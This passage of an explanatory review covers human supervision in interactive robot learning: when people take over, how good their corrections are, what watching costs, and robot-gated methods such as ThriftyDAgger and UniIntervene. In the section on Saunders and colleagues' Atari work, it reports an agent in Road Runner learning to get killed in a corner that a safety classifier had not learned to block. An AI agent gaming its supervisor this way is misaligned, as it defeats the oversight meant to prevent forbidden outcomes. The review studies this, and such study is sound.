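The finding may partly reflect the study's protocol, in which participants intervened when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. The tasks were also slow and harmless, so participants could wait for progress to stall before intervening, which a driving instructor can't do when reacting to a cyclist.

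### How good the corrections are

The team scored each action by comparing how long the task would take after it with how long it would take after the best action:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^{*})}$$

Here n(s, a) is the number of steps to the goal if the robot takes action a and then acts perfectly. The best action, a*, scores 1. People's actions averaged 1.91 in demonstrations and 3.16 during takeovers. Takeovers may score worse partly because the person has to start from whatever awkward position the robot has reached.

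The order of these scores is more reliable than their size. One clumsy movement followed by perfect play should usually waste only a step or two, so an average above 3 suggests that a few mistakes wasted many more or that the learned values were inaccurate.

A second measure scores each whole takeover by its average progress per step. For example, a ten-step takeover that reduces the remaining distance from 40 steps to 34 scores 0.6. By this measure, 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the near-optimal policy would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from the goal.

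The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. HACO and PVP assume it always is, so by this measure their training signal would have been wrong in at least 30 per cent of corrections. Those methods were designed for driving, where corrections may be more reliable.

People also often favoured a different solution from the one the robot learned. For instance, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot learned to grasp it from the right. Both can work, but a robot that strictly copies the corrections is trained towards both at once.

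### A more realistic simulated supervisor

The team turned its first finding into a simple model of when people take over:

$$P(\text{takeover})=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \Delta_k<\delta\\ \beta & \text{if } \Delta_k\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

$\Delta_k$ is how much the value of the robot's state has risen over the last k steps. Suppose k is 10 and δ is 0.05. If the value has risen from 0.40 to 0.42, the gain is less than δ, so progress is too slow and the probability of a takeover is α. If it has risen to 0.50, the probability is only β. The team chose one k and one δ for all participants and tasks, then tested the model on held-out data.

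| Rule for predicting takeovers | Predictions that were right | Real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| When the robot's action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| When progress stalls | 18% | 61% |

The progress rule was the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong, so it is a poor guide to what a particular person will do at a given moment.

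It did better at predicting which learning algorithm would work best with real people. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs total. The robot had 8,000 steps to learn to lift an object and 12,000 to learn to move a can. Q-OIL had the highest success rate. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on copying poor corrections, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. HIL-SERL also needed far more help than Q-OIL.

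The team then repeated the comparison with each of the three rules in place of the human supervisors. The progress rule ranked all six algorithms in the same order as the real participants, a rank correlation of 1. The other two rules gave different rankings, with random takeovers making HIL-SERL look better and takeovers based on poor actions favouring HG-DAgger. Many of the simulated experiments in earlier sections also based takeovers on poor actions, so their rankings might change with real supervisors.

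The perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems, because each algorithm had only four human-supervised runs per task and the order of two algorithms that both fail is close to arbitrary. More participants could easily have produced a different human ranking.

### How a robot's record affects its supervisor

People's corrections also depend on how well the robot usually performs. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm to a different place. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 75 per cent for the other half. The robot followed a script, though participants believed it was learning from them.

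The team also varied how the robot moved. It took a direct path, exaggerated its movement to reveal its target early (*legible* motion), or started towards the wrong target. This had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary. The robot's success rate did:

| Reported average | Robot with 25% success | Robot with 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
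| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected attempts | 4.1% | 7.1% |

People also corrected the better robot about a second earlier, except when its movements were misleading. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The researchers had expected people to trust the capable robot too much.

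The figures in the table contradict each other. The worse robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3 per cent of those, each person left about 5.4 failures uncorrected, along with at most 16 successes. About a quarter of the uncorrected attempts would then have been failures, but the table gives 4.1 per cent. Differences between participants could lower the expected figure, but no lower than 8.5 per cent.

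If the labels of the two robots were swapped, the first two rows would imply about 4 per cent in the last row for the better robot and 9 per cent for the poorer one, close to the reported 4.1 and 7.1. The original expectation would then be correct. The labels could also be swapped in the timing results. The timing analysis also treats every correction as independent, although each person gave dozens, so its results look more certain than they are.

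With either labelling, people missed 3 to 11 per cent of failures while watching a single slow robot, and they expected to be paid more if it succeeded. EIL and MILE learn from the times when people don't take over, so they would treat some of these failures as acceptable behaviour.

### What it costs to watch

A supervisor has to watch even when nothing goes wrong, so each correction takes longer to collect as the agent improves. An hour of watching produces 360 corrections if the person takes over every ten seconds, but only six if the agent needs help every ten minutes.

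In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to replace the human supervisor with a program. They defined a "catastrophe" in each of three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game at reduced speed and checked every move the agent proposed. If a move would cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a classifier to imitate these decisions, and the classifier blocked catastrophic moves while the agent practised at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

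The catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting the agent's own shields in Space Invaders. The agents learned both games well without causing any catastrophes, whereas unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Agents that were penalised for bad moves but not blocked from making them went on making them at a low rate. In Pong, the agent went so long without a catastrophe that it forgot the penalty for one. After it had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent. A long safe period is therefore not enough evidence that supervision of this kind of agent can end.

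The time a person needs to spend watching is

$$C = t\times\rho\times N$$

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. The ratio was this low because the untrained agent kept attempting forbidden moves.

Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent, a person would have to watch continuously for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples, or for about 11 months at eight hours a day. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take at least a year. They suggest using agents that deliberately seek catastrophes early on, so that the person sees more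 per hour.

The classifier failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe it had to prevent was dying on the first level. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of that level than by moving on to the harder second one. The classifier blocked the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there to be killed. The classifier had probably seen nothing like this in training, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. When a forbidden outcome raises an agent's score, the agent will in effect search for ways to reach it that its supervisor doesn't block.

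### Delays and lapses of attention

Saunders and colleagues checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Road Runner classifier and found mistakes in the labels, even though two of the researchers had done the supervising. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent. A small number of labeling mistakes can therefore make a program that learns from them perform much worse.

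Slowing the game down avoided the problem of reaction time. The 0.8 seconds is the average time spent examining a frame, not a measured reaction time, but a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. Sirius compensates for late takeovers by discarding the data from the two seconds before each one. This keeps the learner from copying a mistake but doesn't prevent the accident. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could avert, but in many driving accidents the car can no longer stop by the time the danger is obvious.

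There is little evidence on fatigue. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so practice seems to have mattered more than tiredness. But a session of 64 attempts is too short to show what happens over a working day. Boredom could also be a greater problem with a robot that rarely fails than with the one in this experiment, which needed correcting in a quarter or more of its attempts.

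### Letting the robot call for help

In robot-gated methods, the robot calls the supervisor when it needs help, so the supervisor can do other work in the meantime. SafeDAgger, an early example, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. If so, the robot hands over control, then takes it back as soon as the classifier predicts agreement. In practice, control can pass back and forth every few steps.

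Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, argue that these switches are a large part of the cost. They define the supervisor's burden as

$$B = L\,C + D$$

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time each one takes, and D is the time spent in control. Suppose a person spends 20 time units in control and each switch takes five. Ten short takeovers involve 20 switches and cost 120 units, while two long ones cost 40. The formula gives no cost to watching, which is reasonable only if the person really can do something else in between.

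LazyDAgger hands control to the person under the same condition as SafeDAgger but waits longer to take it back. While the person is steering, the system can measure the difference between their action and the robot's instead of predicting it. It takes back control only when this difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. During training, it also adds random noise to the person's actions, so the robot gets examples of recovering from a wider range of positions.

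In three simulated walking tasks with a trained agent as the supervisor, LazyDAgger switched control 46 to 79 per cent less often than SafeDAgger. A further test used each method's switching rule on a real robot that had to smooth and fold a cloth, with a person on call and no further learning. Over ten trials each, LazyDAgger's rule succeeded eight times with 21 switches, and SafeDAgger's succeeded twice with 53. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not request help when it needed it.

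### Novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

A robot can also get into trouble in a familiar situation. For example, a robot threading a ring over a cylinder may have encountered the ring wedged against the side many times and still be unable to free it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) therefore has the robot call for human help if several copies of its policy disagree about what to do (*novelty*) or if its estimated chance of success is too low (*risk*).

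The supervisor chooses a budget, such as 1 per cent of steps, and the computer sets the thresholds to match. At 1 per cent, the robot calls for help when either measure is higher than in 99 per cent of the states it has visited before. It takes back control only when its action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median.

The team tested the method on the ring task in simulation. The table shows the average number of human actions in successful training runs, and how often the trained robot succeeded alone and with a person available. With HG-DAgger, the person watched and decided when to step in.

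| Method | Human actions per run | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 19.8 | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | 13.2 | 48% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | 20.3 | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 43.6 | 73% | 100% |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best robot but used more than twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data rather than better timing. A person who was watching rescued every run. But LazyDAgger did little better with a person on call than without one, so it must often have called for help too late, handed control back too early or not called at all.

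That advantage disappeared when ten participants each supervised three simulated robots at once on the same task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously instead.

| Method | Takeovers | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
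| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

While participants also played a card game, robots using ThriftyDAgger completed 80 per cent more tasks than those using HG-DAgger. Participants reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Robots using SafeDAgger interrupted so often that performance suffered on both the robots' tasks and the card game. The experiment supports having robots call for help when people's attention is divided, but the task was simulated, so mistakes such as dropping a ring harmed nobody.

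### Learning when a person would object

Disagreement between copies of a policy is an indirect sign of trouble. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples from MetaDrive. When the car ahead turned suddenly, a person saw the need to intervene, but disagreement stayed low. Later, disagreement triggered a request for help on a bend the agent could already handle.

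Their method, AIM, learns from takeovers when a person is likely to object. After a few runs in which the person decides when to take over, it fits action values with PVP's labels reversed:

$$\ell = \bigl(Q(s,a_h)+1\bigr)^2 + f\,\bigl(Q(s,a_n)-1\bigr)^2$$

The target is −1 for the person's action and +1 for the agent's. The factor f is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise, so AIM doesn't give the same action both labels, which PVP can do. The Q-learning update without a reward spreads these values to earlier states, so the agent can call the person before it makes a mistake. It calls when the value of its intended action exceeds a threshold, and takes control back when its action is close enough to the person's.

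As the agent learns to act like the person, fewer of its actions get the +1 label and it asks for help less often. Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40 per cent in takeover cost and learning efficiency. But AIM gets its labels only from states where a person has already been in control, so the agent won't ask for help if a new kind of hazard resembles none of those states.

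### Automating the takeover itself

Two systems from 2026 automate the correction as well as the decision to intervene. Both build on HIL-SERL and were tested on a real robot arm. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use a trigger that resembles the behaviour of Q-OIL's participants. A network estimates how close the robot is to success, V, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

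$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\bigl[\varepsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\bigr]$$

Suppose ε is 0.02, K is 3 and γ_r is 0.9. If V has stayed at 0.3 for three steps, R is 0.7 × 0.02 × 2.71, or about 0.038. If V has stayed at 0.9, R is only 0.005, because the robot has nearly finished. When the predicted R is high enough, the system finds the most similar past failure in its memory, looks up a good state reached later in that run, and moves the robot towards it.

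Over five tasks, people controlled 14.6 per cent of training steps, compared with 34.3 per cent under HIL-SERL alone. Success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, a relative improvement of 8.6 per cent. With 20 test runs per task, two equally good policies would show a gap this large roughly one time in six, so the reduction in human control is the stronger result. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value estimate can trigger recovery too early or too late, and that the memory may contain nothing useful for a new kind of failure.

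The successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns when to help while the robot is training. A scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler learns by a form of Q-learning from the task reward, minus a small penalty for using either kind of help. The system occasionally withholds help to test what the robot can do alone, and extends these periods if the robot does well.

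| Average over five tasks | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene's advantage in success rate over HIL-SERL disappeared in this second study. The amount of human control depends heavily on the operator and the setup. On the whiteboard-wiping task, the share of human control under HIL-SERL rose from 30.5 per cent in the first paper to 63.1 per cent in the second. Under UniIntervene it was 10.9 per cent in both, so the second figure may come from the first paper rather than a new run.

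UniIntervene++ did not reduce how much help the robot needed. A person or an automated controller intervened in 56 per cent of training steps, and nearly all of this help was automated. But the robot became more independent over time. In a ring-moving task, its own policy was in control 36 per cent of the time early in training and 91 per cent at the end.

Much of the help came from the planning program. The team tested the robot without it on two tasks, and the robot never succeeded at either. Such a program has to contain knowledge about the task, such as when to open and close the gripper. Preparing it has much in common with reward engineering, and the human-control figures don't include that work.

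UniIntervene++ also helped when the robot did not detect its own mistake. In the ring task, the gripper sometimes closed without grasping the ring. AutoSERL, an earlier automated method, corrected only the arm's position, so it steered the arm back to the demonstrated path and continued without the ring. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again.

Lin and colleagues still keep a human override, mainly for unsafe movements early in training. In the ring task, which took 131 minutes, people controlled 0.3 per cent of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But an override can prevent an accident only if somebody is watching, so the task could still require more than two hours of attention.
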